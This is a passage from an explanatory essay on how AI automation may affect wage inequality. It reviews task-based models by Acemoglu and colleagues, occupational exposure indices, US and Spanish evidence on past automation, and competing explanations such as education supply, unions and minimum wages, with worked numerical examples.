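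If automation extended down to the simplest tasks, no workers would be left below the automated range. Pay gaps would then widen at every level, and the lowest-paid would lose the most relative to everyone else. That would be worse for equality than the loss of middle tasks that the four-step argument describes.

The scenario is a projection based on an assumption about which tasks AI will affect. Acemoglu and Loebbing acknowledge considerable uncertainty about this.

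### Is AI strongest near the bottom?

Recent estimates place the tasks AI can do higher up the pay range. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) estimated how easily developers could train AI to perform 17,951 work tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and is rewarded for doing it well. They had language models score each task on eight features, such as whether a computer can simulate the setting and whether anyone can check the result. Tasks that need a human body scored zero.

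The average score, out of 100, rises from 34.2 for the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. That looks like interior automation, but it peaks between the 70th and 80th percentiles instead of near the 30th. If displacement followed the same pattern, the main result would imply that pay gaps narrow across most of the range and widen only near the top. The Gini coefficient could even fall, because small pay cuts above about the 65th to 70th percentile reduce it.

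The hump is shallow, though, and scores vary widely among jobs with similar pay. Data entry keyers score 76 and insurance claims clerks 70, among the highest of all occupations, while dishwashers and hotel cleaners score zero. A low-paid clerk is much more exposed than a typical worker on the same wage. After accounting for seniority, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found no clear relationship between an occupation's salary and its score.

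Those zeros are a problem for the AI scenario, in which the model has AI reach the lowest-paid workers because their tasks are next to the ones machines already do. Much low-paid work is physical, such as washing dishes, and a language model cannot do it. Without capable robots, AI would stop at the lower-paid office and sales jobs. Dishwashers would keep their own tasks but still face competition from the people who lost those jobs. The outcome would be closer to the polarization of 1980 to 2016 than to the AI scenario.

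Other measures show a stronger link between high pay and exposure to AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares six measures of occupations' exposure and finds that the four most recent all rise with median salary. The result depends partly on how researchers build the measure. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate nearly 19,000 tasks. Exposure shifted towards better-paid occupations when they gave the models news reports, research and details of the workplace. It shifted further when they adjusted the ratings to match what people use Claude for, but that further shift may reflect who uses Claude as much as what AI can do.

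This kind of exposure is also weaker evidence of lost work, because Mouchel and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, whether or not a person is still involved. A lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time is highly exposed and may earn more as a result. The reinforcement learning index suits the wage model better, because developers use reinforcement learning to make a system do a task on its own.

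### An AI that is good at complex tasks

The model was fitted to the years 1980 to 2016, so it reflects the weaknesses of the machines of that time. It sets a machine's productivity at the most complex tasks to practically zero. That was reasonable for spreadsheets and welding robots, but not for the AI of 2026, which can do research-level mathematics and much of a professional programmer's work. Computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average score in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, at 56.1, ahead of office and administrative support at 53.2.

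The model depends on comparative advantage, so AI could be good at complex tasks without overturning the result. An AI might write better legal arguments than most lawyers and still save a firm more money by processing its invoices. The direction of automation changes only if AI's advantage over people is greater in the most complex tasks than in the simplest ones. In that case, automation would eventually reach the most complex tasks, and the same mechanism would narrow pay gaps instead of widening them.

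Some evidence suggests that the most senior jobs are still hard to automate. Executives have the lowest average score of any seniority level in the reinforcement learning index, at 34.2, compared with 37.0 for entry-level workers. Chief executives rank high on older measures of exposure to language models but low on this one, because it is hard to simulate a company or to tell quickly whether a strategy was right. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) suggests that companies may also lack the organised information that AI needs for complex work, especially where much of the relevant knowledge is in employees' heads. Better models alone would not solve that problem, although companies have a strong incentive to solve it.

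### Skills that do not fit on one scale

The model ranks everyone on a single scale of skill. Acemoglu and Loebbing show that this can still allow for two kinds of skill, abstract and manual:

productivity = (abstract skill)^x × (manual skill)^(1 − x)

Here *x* is the complexity of the task. The simplest tasks use only manual skill and the most complex use only abstract skill. One scale is enough as long as the ratio of abstract to manual skill rises steadily with *x*.

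Real workers often break this rule. An electrician may earn more than a claims clerk while relying more on manual skill. In the model, a displaced clerk competes most directly with people whose pay is slightly higher or lower. In reality, the clerk cannot do an electrician's job, or drive a lorry without a licence, and will probably apply for work as a receptionist or shop assistant. Displacing clerks could therefore spare some workers who earn about the same, and lower the wages of people who earn much less by more than a single scale implies.

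When several skills matter, the effect on inequality can also change direction as AI improves, as Benzell and Myers showed for workers in the same job. They found that equality comes soonest when AI improves at all tasks at a similar rate. So far, AI has improved much faster at language and code than at manual work.

### Lost hours and lost pay premiums

In the AI scenario everyone who wants a job has one, so automation hurts workers only through lower wages. Historically, hours have fallen too. Acemoglu and colleagues found that US groups of workers who lost 10 percent of their tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016 saw their relative wages fall by 12 percent and their hours per person by 8.2 percent. Together, these declines cut relative earnings by about 19 percent, but a model with full employment would capture only the wage part.

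The model also assumes that employers pay people only what they could earn elsewhere. Many pay more, for example because a union bargained for it or they want to keep experienced staff. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $24 an hour, and the clerk's next-best job pays $20. Automating the job saves the insurer the full $24, so employers have the most reason to automate jobs that pay such premiums. The clerk loses the $4 premium on top of any general fall in clerks' wages.

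*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows that automation targets jobs that pay a premium over what similar workers earn elsewhere, which makes wage losses larger. Automation also narrows pay differences among workers with the same skills, because clerks who lose the premium end up closer in pay to similar clerks who never had it. The group as a whole still falls further behind the highest-paid workers.

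## How much past automation widened pay gaps

Economists base their models of AI and pay, including the one Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted to the United States, on the apparently large effects of automation on American wages since 1980. But wages also depend on how many people go to college, union strength and the minimum wage, and some economists think these matter more than automation. If they are right, the experience since 1980 gives less reason to expect office automation to widen pay gaps again.

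### How to measure lost tasks

Nobody kept a record of which tasks machines took from which workers, so *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) inferred this from falls in each industry's labour share, the part of its income that workers receive. That share tends to fall when a machine takes over a task, because money that used to pay a worker goes to the machine's owner.

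Acemoglu and Restrepo sorted American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country. For each industry a group works in, they multiplied three numbers, and then added up the results:

task displacement = Σ (share of the group's pay earned in the industry × relative specialization in its routine jobs × percentage fall in its labour share)

Relative specialization is the share of the group's pay in that industry that comes from routine jobs, divided by the same share for everyone in the industry. The link to wages is then:

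change in log wage = a + b × task displacement + effects of other influences

The constant *a* is the same for every group. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in later work with Kong that losing 10 percent of tasks was associated with a 12 percent fall in relative wages, so *b* is about −1.2.

Suppose insurers automate and their labour share falls by 20 percent, while no other industry changes. Routine jobs account for 40 percent of all pay in insurance. Two hypothetical groups of workers each earn a quarter of their pay from insurers.

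| | Workers without degrees | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their insurance pay from routine jobs | 60% | 20% |
| Relative specialization | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task displacement | 0.25 × 1.5 × 20% = 7.5% | 0.25 × 0.5 × 20% = 2.5% |
| Predicted effect on pay | −9% | −3% |

The pay gap between the groups widens by about 6 percent. A claims clerk, whose work is routine, counts as having lost tasks only if the labour share of the clerk's industry fell. To check that the combination of routine work and a falling labour share mattered, Acemoglu and Restrepo also measured separately how much each group relied on routine jobs, on industries with falling labour shares, and on growing or shrinking industries.

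A labour share can fall for reasons other than automation, such as when a company with few competitors raises its prices and keeps the extra profit. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated their analysis using only the part of the fall that they could link to an industry's use of robots, specialized machinery and software. They concluded that their measure mostly captures automation and, to a lesser degree, offshoring.

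### What the 50 to 70 percent refers to

Task displacement accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the differences between these groups in how their wages changed from 1980 to 2016. In remarks that Robohub published, Acemoglu described the figure as a share of the "changes or variation between group inequality". People often make the larger claim that it is a share of the whole rise in wage inequality, as the *International AI Safety Report* did in 2025.

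The calculation uses each group's average wage, so it leaves out differences within groups. A growing pay gap between two graduates of the same age, sex, race and origin would not show up in the figure. If, for instance, differences between groups made up half of the total rise in inequality, 50 to 70 percent of that half would be only 25 to 35 percent of the total.

Some changes in group wages also narrowed pay gaps. Women's pay rose closer to men's over these decades. Helping to explain those gains raises a variable's score as much as helping to explain why less educated men fell behind.

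The figure also covers only relative wages. Anything that raised all wages equally, such as the productivity effect, is absorbed into the equation's constant. The equation can therefore show that bookkeepers fell behind accountants, but not whether bookkeepers became poorer.

### Spain from 2000 to 2019

Researchers have since used a similar method in Spain, where inequality rose rapidly after 2000. Sebastian, Salas-Rojo and colleagues (2026), in *New technologies and the rise of wage inequality*, sorted full-time employees aged 25 to 65 into 408 groups by sex, age, education and region. They measured each group's exposure to automation in 2000 by how much routine work its jobs involved compared with abstract work, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then estimated:

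change in log wage = a + b × log wage in 2000 + c × exposure in 2000 + effects of other influences

The other influences included trade, education, employment rates and companies' profit margins. With all of them in the equation, *c* was −0.89, so more exposed groups had much slower wage growth.

Rising wages might cause exposure, rather than the reverse, since companies may automate where labour is becoming expensive. To account for this, Sebastian and colleagues predicted each group's exposure from the industries its members had worked in years earlier and from how routine the work of *other* groups in those industries was. Using predicted exposure, they estimated *c* at −1.01. They also calculated that an unmeasured influence would have to explain about a third of the remaining variation in both exposure and wage growth to reduce the uncorrected estimate to zero. Spain's construction boom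 and crash could also have affected the estimate, but controlling for the size of the construction sector made no significant difference.

Removing the estimated effect of automation from each group's 2019 wage lowers the Gini coefficient of those wages by 21.5 percent.

Sebastian and colleagues calculated this number from the logarithms of the groups' average wages. In 2019 the Gini of those logarithms was 0.026, while the Gini of the average wages themselves was 0.232. Automation accounts for 21.5 percent of the 0.026, but it may account for a different share of the 0.232.

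The Gini of logarithms can also fall when pay ratios stay the same. The natural logarithm of a 20,000-euro salary is about 9.9, and a 65 percent raise for everyone would add 0.5 to each person's logarithm. That would leave the ordinary Gini unchanged but lower the Gini of the logarithms by about 5 percent. Removing the effect of automation raises pay for nearly every group, so part of the 21.5 percent comes from the general rise in pay rather than from narrower pay gaps.

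The result for education doesn't have this problem, because raising everyone's pay by the same percentage doesn't change the difference in average log pay between two groups. Without automation, the gap in average log pay between highly educated and less educated workers would have been 43 percent smaller, or 64 percent smaller with an older index of routine work. The size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the American estimates.

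The Spanish evidence is less clear about the middle of the pay range. Sebastian and colleagues found wage losses concentrated there after accounting for other influences, but the least educated workers lost the most from automation. Without it, the bottom tenth's share of log wages would have been 2.2 percent higher and the middle half's only 0.15 percent higher. This looks more like low-paid workers falling behind high-paid ones than like middle earners falling behind both.

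### Office software, factory robots and offshoring

Both studies cover factory work as well as office work, so neither headline figure shows how much office software alone widened pay gaps. Acemoglu and Restrepo's routine jobs include machine operators as well as bookkeepers, and the technologies Robohub lists range from assembly lines to self-checkout machines and call-centre systems. The Spanish index of routine work combines being exact and repeating the same tasks with working at the speed of a machine.

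Studies of robots cannot show how automating office work has affected pay gaps, because the main international database covers only industrial robots. In Spain, these are concentrated in car and electronics factories and hardly affect workplaces such as claims departments.

The closest estimate for office work comes from another index that Sebastian and colleagues tested, which counts routine cognitive tasks and ignores routine manual ones. Groups with more of this work also had slower wage growth, and the simple estimate, before adding controls, was almost the same as for their main index (−0.81 compared with −0.80). When they used predicted exposure, the estimate was −2.94, but the prediction was weak, so this larger number is not reliable. The index also picks up repetitive factory jobs. The results support the view that people doing routine mental work fell behind in pay, but they don't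 give a trustworthy figure for how much.

Sebastian and colleagues also describe research by the economist Michael Webb, who compared the wording of patents with job descriptions to see which occupations each technology could affect. Robot patents overlapped most with low-skilled jobs and software patents with middle-skilled ones. If that is right, the past effects of software are more relevant to clerks than those of robots, but the combined estimates do not separate the two.

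Offshoring is particularly hard to separate from office automation. A company can move bookkeeping abroad or hand it to a computer partly because the work follows rules and needs nobody on the premises. The Spanish researchers scored jobs on whether people could do them from elsewhere and found that this had no significant effect on long-run wage growth once they accounted for automation. However, their score doesn't measure whether the jobs actually moved.

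### Did American jobs polarize at all?

By 2010, many economists thought they understood how computers had changed the American job market. The Hamilton Project's *The polarization of job opportunities in the US labor market* (2010) described job polarization in both office and factory work. The four-step argument about AI assumes much the same pattern.

Hunt and Nunn, the economists who found more Americans in the top band of hourly pay and slightly fewer in the bottom one, think this account of the past is wrong. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, they object mainly to using an occupation's average wage to represent what its workers earn. In 1983 only three of 330 detailed occupations had an average wage at or below the 10th percentile of individual wages, so most badly paid people worked in occupations that were not badly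 paid on average. Between 1973 and 2018, 86 percent of the rise in wage inequality took place within occupations rather than between them.

Most of the growth in inequality was among people with the same kind of job. This is strong evidence against the idea that pay gaps widened mainly because clerks became cleaners, since such moves change how many people work in high-paid and low-paid occupations.

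The timing also fits poorly with the automation explanation. The only growth in low-paid occupations that Hunt and Nunn accept as real happened between 2002 and 2012, long after computers had arrived and inequality had started to rise. *Job Polarization in the U.S.*, an earlier reassessment, also found that the supposed shift towards polarization in the 1990s disappeared when occupations were coded consistently.

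Women hold most clerical jobs, yet as a group they moved up the pay range. Hunt and Nunn found that, after adjusting for booms and recessions, the share of women in the lowest wage band had fallen considerably since 1982 and the share in the highest had risen considerably. Men moved down in the 1980s, but the decline of factory work could explain this at least as well as the decline of office work. Rising education could have hidden a loss of middle-wage jobs, but Hunt and Nunn still found no polarization when they held age and education constant.

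Those who attribute wider pay gaps to automation have a good reply to much of this. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare the wages of groups of people, so their result does not depend on whether low-paid occupations grew. A bookkeeper who keeps the same job can fall behind in pay because software has made the skill less valuable, and that would show up as a growing gap within an occupation. Falling demand for routine work can also reduce the number of people who become clerks without pushing anyone into the lowest-paid jobs.

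Autor, whose earlier work did much to establish the idea of polarization, has pointed out that low-paid occupations account for a growing share of jobs among workers without college degrees. This growth may not be visible in the workforce as a whole because more people now have degrees. Hunt and Nunn accept that this is possible and hard to test, and that computers may have raised wage inequality. But they object to treating the shifting mix of occupations as proof that computers did so.

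### The supply of graduates

Technology is only one side of the account that Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist, gave to a meeting of central bankers. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, explains the pay gap between college graduates and other workers by comparing how fast employers' demand for graduates grows with how fast colleges supply them. His model implies:

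change in log pay gap = (growth in relative demand for graduates − growth in their relative supply) ÷ σ

Here σ measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. If σ is 2 and demand grows by 4 percent a year while supply grows by 3 percent, the gap widens by 0.5 percent a year. If supply growth then slows to 1 percent, the gap widens by 1.5 percent a year, even though technology is advancing no faster than before.

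The supply of educated workers did grow more slowly. Americans born in 1951 spent 5.9 more years in education, on average, than those born in 1876, but those born in 1993 spent only 1.1 more years than those born in 1951. The slowdown reached the workforce at about the time companies were buying computers, so a rise in inequality after 1980 is not enough to show that computers caused it.

An earlier expansion of education had also reduced office workers' relative pay. Around 1910 the United States began to expand its high schools rapidly, and many more people became qualified for office work. Katz says this helped greatly reduce the pay advantage of white-collar workers by 1960, even though demand for them kept growing.

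According to Katz, rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 percent between 2000 and 2023. These figures can overlap with Acemoglu and Restrepo's 50 to 70 percent. Automation could be one reason demand for graduates rose, so the same widening gap can count towards both. Katz attributes much of that demand to computers, especially in the 1980s and 1990s.

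Later trends are harder to explain with either account. The college pay gap stopped growing around 2015, although the model Katz had developed with Claudia Goldin predicted that it would keep rising. Overall wage inequality has narrowed modestly over the last decade, though it remains high by historical standards. Companies kept buying software in those years. Even if automation was still pushing pay gaps wider, something else more than offset it, and the same could happen with AI.

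### Unions, minimum wages and employers' power

In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer largely reject technology as the explanation for wider pay gaps. They argue that most workers' wages grew slowly because policy had given employers too much power over them. Their examples include the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. They regard talk of technology as a distraction from these causes.

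The pay gap between middle and low earners grew fast for most of the 1980s and then stopped growing, which fits the history of the minimum wage. Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while inflation cut its buying power by about 30 percent. Automation does not explain as easily why the gap stopped growing just as office computers were spreading, unless computers had begun to affect middle earners instead of low earners.

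The gap between median and high earners is harder to explain by the minimum wage, which has little direct effect on anyone earning the median or more. That gap kept widening long after the gap between low and median earners had stabilized. Weaker unions could explain part of the widening, since unions traditionally raised the pay of workers near the middle.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that declining unions and growing market power did not play a major role in the wage changes they studied, once they accounted for automation. Sebastian and colleagues found that the effect of automation in Spain remained after they controlled for profit margins, but they did not control for unions or the minimum wage.

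These tests are inconclusive because they compare groups of workers, so they cannot detect a loss of bargaining power that held down everyone's pay by the same percentage. Such a loss would do more to explain slow wage growth, the Economic Policy Institute's main concern, than the gaps between groups.

Automation and bargaining power may also affect each other. A union can slow the replacement of its members or win them retraining, while an employer who could buy a machine can more easily refuse a raise. If so, a regression that assigns each cause a separate share of the growth in pay gaps will understate how much one depends on the other.

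The evidence that automation caused some groups' pay to fall behind others' is stronger than the evidence that policy did. The evidence for policy as a cause is strongest for the bottom of the pay range in the 1980s. Neither body of evidence shows that the whole rise in American inequality came from clerks losing their jobs to computers.

### What carries over to AI

Past automation included customer service, which Sebastian and colleagues give as an example of a "so-so" technology, meaning one that saves companies only a little. If AI customer service also saves only a little, past automation is a reasonable guide to what will happen to the workers who lose tasks.

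The link between losing tasks and losing relative pay should also hold for AI, because it does not depend on what kind of machine does the tasks. But different workers may lose tasks. Katz notes that older computers could automate mainly routine tasks, while AI can learn and may automate non-routine ones as well. The American estimates treat routine jobs as the ones at risk, so applying them to AI unchanged assumes that AI will automate the same kind of work as older software.

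Suppose that, in the invented insurance example, AI again reduces the industry's labour share by 20 percent, but this time by taking over non-routine work, which accounts for 60 percent of pay in insurance. Workers without degrees earn 40 percent of their insurance pay from such work, and graduates earn 80 percent. Task displacement is now 3.3 percent for workers without degrees and 6.7 percent for graduates. With the same *b* of −1.2, pay falls by 4 percent for workers without degrees and 8 percent for graduates, so the gap between them narrows.

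In early evidence from Spain, AI seemed to raise inequality by lifting pay at the top, whereas older automation had raised it by holding down pay lower in the range. Between 2015 and 2019, wages grew faster for groups in jobs more exposed to AI, and those groups were mostly well educated and well paid. Sebastian and colleagues estimate that the Gini of log wages would have been 9.9 percent lower in 2019 without AI.

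The evidence for this estimate is much weaker than for the automation estimate. It relies on an index of AI progress between 2010 and 2015 in abilities such as recognizing images, translating and playing games. When Sebastian and colleagues predicted exposure to AI alone, an alternative index based on patents gave no significant result, and its estimate for the Gini had the opposite sign. When they tried to separate the effects of AI and older automation by predicting exposure to both, the result for the main AI index disappeared, while the patent index became significantly linked to faster wage growth. They acknowledge that four years of data are too few to measure the size of the effect.

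The Spanish data also end three years before ChatGPT's release. In 2018, an analyst whose software spotted patterns still had to write the report and decide how to respond, so the software could make the analyst more valuable. AI can now do much of that remaining work, so graduates may not keep gaining as they did from 2015 to 2019.

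## Why automating highly paid work would narrow pay gaps

When machines took over tasks from clerks and factory workers, those workers' pay fell behind that of graduates. If AI takes over graduates' tasks instead, the same mechanism should lower graduates' pay relative to other workers'. In the model in *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), automating highly skilled work always narrows the pay gap between highly skilled and less skilled workers, although it can do so by making both groups poorer.

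### Machines that compete with both groups

Like Acemoglu and Autor's three-group model, this one ranks tasks by complexity, but it has only two groups of workers, high-skilled and low-skilled. Most earlier models of this kind did not let machines compete with both groups at once. Here machines can do the simplest tasks and also a separate stretch of complex ones. In an invented company, the work might divide up like this:

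| Tasks, from simplest to most complex | Who does them |
|---|---|
| Recording payments | Machines |
| Answering customers | Low-skilled workers |
| Planning staff rotas | High-skilled workers |
| Forecasting sales | Machines |
| Negotiating a takeover | High-skilled workers |

Low-skill automation extends the work of machines from recording payments to answering customers, while high-skill automation extends it from forecasting sales to negotiating takeovers. A manager who loses the takeover work can plan rotas instead, and may start to take customer work from low-skilled workers.

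For small changes, each group's wage follows a simple rule:

elasticity of substitution × percentage change in the group's wage = percentage change in its share of tasks + percentage change in output

The change in the share of tasks combines the displacement and ripple effects, and the change in output is the productivity effect. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms switch to tasks that have become cheaper. When displaced managers crowd into the tasks still open to them, the price of those tasks must fall before firms will buy more of them. If firms switch readily, a small fall is enough, so losing tasks reduces wages less.

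Suppose the elasticity is 2 and new AI raises output by 3 percent. If high-skilled workers lose 10 percent of their task share and nobody else loses any, high-skilled wages change by (−10 + 3) ÷ 2, or −3.5 percent. The table also includes a case with ripple effects and uses starting wages of $60 and $24 an hour.

| | Change in task share, high-skilled | Change in task share, low-skilled | High-skilled wage | Low-skilled wage | Ratio |
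|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | – | $60.00 | $24.00 | 2.50 |
| Without ripple effects | −10% | 0% | $57.90 (−3.5%) | $24.36 (+1.5%) | 2.38 |
| With ripple effects | −7% | −4% | $58.80 (−2%) | $23.88 (−0.5%) | 2.46 |

Higher output raises the pay of high-skill and low-skill workers by the same proportion, so the ratio between their pay depends only on which group loses the larger share of its tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that this is always the group whose work is automated, because displaced workers can shift some of their loss to the other group by taking over its tasks, but never all of it. High-skill automation therefore narrows the pay gap, while low-skill automation widens it.

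Ripple effects can still undo most of the narrowing. In the example, high-skilled wages fall by 5 percentage points relative to low-skilled wages without ripple effects, but by only 1.5 points with them. The difference depends on how far managers move into simpler work. If they soon lose their advantage over the people already doing it, they stop there and bear most of the loss themselves. If they keep their advantage, they move much further into the clerks' work, and in the extreme case both groups lose equally and the pay gap stays the same.

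Something similar seems to have happened in the United States after 2000, well before AI could do much professional work. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite research by the economists Beaudry, Green and Sand, who found that demand for cognitive skills had fallen and that high-skilled workers had moved into less demanding jobs, displacing the people in them.

### When the result can fail

Automating a complex task narrows the pay gap only if highly skilled people were doing it. Suppose graduates are so scarce that a bank has its clerks assess mortgage applications. If an AI takes over the assessments, it displaces clerks and widens the gap, even though the work is complex. Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude this case from their main result by assuming that high-skilled workers are plentiful enough to be the ones competing with machines in complex tasks.

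They also assume that firms can separate any task from the rest of a job, which is a strong assumption for managers. A manager may be able to settle a dispute between two employees only because they hired both of them and set their targets. If a company automates hiring and target-setting, it could make the manager's remaining work harder.

*Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (Bloom, Prettner and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar result by different reasoning. In its model, AI narrows the pay gap between graduates and other workers only if firms can substitute AI for graduates more easily than they can substitute graduates for other workers. AI makes graduate-level work more plentiful, which hurts the graduates it can replace. But it also reduces the need for other workers if firms can use graduate-level work in place of theirs.

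In their numerical illustration, graduates initially earn 2.00 times as much as other workers. The ratio falls to 1.62 when the stock of AI is worth as much as the stock of industrial robots, and to 1.52 when it is worth twice as much. The direction of the change follows from their condition, but its size depends on the units they chose. They measure AI in dollars and labor in number of workers. If they had measured AI in thousands of dollars and changed nothing else, the ratio would have fallen only to 1.98 instead of 1.62.

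### Who is missing from the model

Acemoglu and Restrepo count clerks and bookkeepers as low-skilled, along with welders and assemblers. They leave out low-paid personal service workers because automation had hardly affected them. Their model therefore compares managers and professionals with workers near the middle of the pay range and excludes the lowest-paid workers.

The low-skilled and high-skilled groups also overlap. Accountants are on the list of low-skilled workers, but Acemoglu and Restrepo count accounting among the high-skilled work they expect AI to automate. American accountants earn well above median pay, so automating their work would probably narrow pay gaps however they are classified.

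The ratio in this model comes closest to the upper-half gap and doesn't measure the gap between clerks and cleaners. If displaced managers pushed down clerks' pay, that lower gap would narrow, unless clerks then competed for cleaning jobs and pushed down cleaners' pay too. Capturing these effects requires a model with at least three groups of workers, or a continuous ranking of workers like the one Acemoglu and Loebbing use.

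### Narrower gaps with everyone poorer

In the example with ripple effects, the pay gap narrows even though both groups lose. The ratio of managers' pay to clerks' pay falls from 2.50 to 2.46, but a clerk on $24 an hour ends up 12 cents worse off because managers are competing for the clerk's work.

Low-skilled workers gain only if output grows by more than the share of tasks they lose, which is 4 percent in this case. Replacing managers will not necessarily raise output that much, even though managers are expensive, because an AI that costs nearly as much as the manager it replaces raises output very little. Such an AI is a "so-so" technology, like some customer service bots.

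Wages do better once the supply of machines has had time to grow. At first, demand for the new machines pushes up their price, which reduces the savings. As firms build more of them, the price comes back down and output rises further. If output in the example eventually grows by 6 percent instead of 3, low-skilled wages end up 1 percent higher than at the start, and high-skilled wages only 0.5 percent lower.

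Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that automating high-skilled work always raises low-skilled wages in the long run. Once the price of machines has returned to its old level, total pay is higher and high-skilled wages have fallen relative to low-skilled wages, so low-skilled wages must have risen. High-skilled workers may be permanently worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that taxing capital to reduce inequality could backfire, because it would discourage the investment that makes wages recover.

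The proof does not establish how many years this takes, and it assumes that workers earn no more than they could produce elsewhere. Managers with bargaining power often earn more than that. Suppose a manager earns $100 an hour but could produce only $70 worth of output an hour in another job, and an AI system costs $90 an hour. The company saves $10 an hour by switching, but the economy spends $90 to replace someone who then produces $70, so it loses $20 an hour even as pay gaps narrow. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that high-skill automation could do more harm than low-skill automation in this way if high-skilled workers have more bargaining power.

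Some people would accept losses for professionals as a matter of fairness. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, would welcome AI that let less-educated workers capture more of the benefits of technology. Baker writes that professionals who lost out would be unhappy, but so were the millions of manufacturing workers who lost their jobs because of trade policy. This argument supports high-skill automation only if less-educated workers gain from it.

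### Would cheaper lawyers help?

Workers can also gain as customers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (April 2026) that if AI eliminated half of all high-wage jobs, such as those of lawyers, consultants and psychiatrists, people on low and middle incomes would pay less for these services. There would also be fewer people on high incomes.

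Lower prices for professional services increase what a wage can buy but don't change the wage itself, so they don't affect the Gini coefficient of earnings. They make living standards more equal only if low earners spend a larger share of their income on these services than high earners do. Suppose the price of these services halves. A household that earns $40,000 and spends 1 percent of it on them saves $200, or 0.5 percent of its income. A household that earns $200,000 and spends 3 percent saves $3,000, or 1.5 percent.

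The buyer of highly paid work is often a company. Corporate clients increasingly use AI and their own legal teams for work they used to send to law firms, according to *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026). Consultants also work mainly for organisations. The savings from automation reach low-paid people only if those organisations cut their prices or raise wages.

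So far, hourly rates for legal services have not fallen, although firms have been investing in AI. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Rates Report 2026* (2025) reports that they rose 7.4 percent in 2025, compared with inflation of 2.8 percent. Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) attributes the revenue growth partly to record increases in billing rates.

A client's bill also depends on how many hours the lawyers work. In Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026), officials of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright say that clients pay less when AI saves time, because the firm charges only for hours worked. With rates up 7.4 percent, the same work costs less if AI cuts the hours by more than about 7 percent. Firms don't disclose their billing formulas, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often that happens, but rising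 revenue shows that clients as a group are not spending less.

These figures leave out people who never hire lawyers. If a tenant who would otherwise have had no advice asks a chatbot about an eviction notice, the benefit doesn't appear in any law firm's accounts. For people on low incomes, this benefit could matter more than a corporate lawyer's hourly rate.

The price argument applies equally to office automation. If AI replaces claims clerks, insurance becomes cheaper, and people on low incomes probably buy more insurance than legal advice. ITIF's wage argument, that fewer people would earn high incomes, is therefore stronger.

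AI could also reduce professionals' pay by letting more people do their work. Autor and Thompson suggest that it could open up exclusive occupations, such as those in law and health care, to workers with suitable training and AI tools. Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* similarly describes how automating some tasks could make many other workers' skills more valuable and enlarge the pool of people who can do the rest of the job. Opening up jobs in this way would narrow pay gaps, because newcomers would earn more than before and established professionals would face more competition. But Autor and Thompson also see a risk that AI will make a few people's expertise more valuable and most people's less valuable.

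### Which managers?

Automating managers' jobs would raise the Gini coefficient if the managers were call-centre team leaders and lower it if they were chief executives. A typical American supervisor of office staff is paid near the 65th percentile. If AI took over the supervising and the team leader went back to answering calls, the Gini would rise, because the whole pay cut would be below about the 70th percentile, where pay cuts increase the Gini.

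Models of management do not always distinguish team leaders from executives. In *Machines and Superstars*, Suh (2023) models AI joining the chain of command and narrowing the gap between workers and managers, and gives call-centre staff and their superiors as an example. It is reasonable for a model to treat a team leader as a manager, since the job consists of solving problems that agents cannot. But in the national pay distribution, the team leader is much closer to the agents than to executives.

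The claim that automating managers would narrow pay gaps is strongest for people well above the 70th percentile of earnings but not at the very top, such as marketing directors, financial analysts and senior accountants. Their work may also be the easiest for AI to do. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that occupations around the 80th percentile of earnings are the most exposed, with about half of their work open to automation. The highest-paid occupations are less exposed, and the lowest-paid are the least exposed.

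Pay cuts around the 80th percentile would lower the Gini coefficient but leave people near the top further ahead of the group just below them. The upper-half gap might hardly change at first, and would narrow only once people from the 80th percentile started competing with those at the 90th.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, written before chatbots came into wide use, Webb (2019) compared patents with job descriptions and found that AI, unlike software and robots, was aimed at high-skilled tasks. Assuming that AI would replace workers as those older technologies had, Webb estimated that it would narrow the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay but leave the top 1 percent unaffected.

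### The highest incomes

ITIF weakens its own case by conceding that doctors who earn half a million dollars a year are not the main source of income inequality, since a basketball star can earn $50 million and a hedge fund manager $500 million. Those stars and managers work in winner-take-all markets, where a small lead over rivals brings a huge reward. ITIF expects AI to leave these markets as they are, unless AI can automate the work of the richest stock traders.

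AI could also turn management into such a market. In the ten-worker example, the Gini fell from 0.300 to 0.240 when one of the two managers took an office job at 40 and the other stayed on 100. If the remaining manager instead uses AI to run both departments and also collects the 60 the colleague lost, for a total of 160, the Gini rises to 0.326. It falls below 0.300 only if the remaining manager earns less than 140.

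The effect on pay gaps depends largely on whether AI replaces a whole layer of managers or lets a few of them do the work of many. Replacing the whole layer would narrow the gap between managers and everyone else. If a few remain, that gap may still narrow on average, while the pay of the best-paid person in the company rises further above everyone else's.

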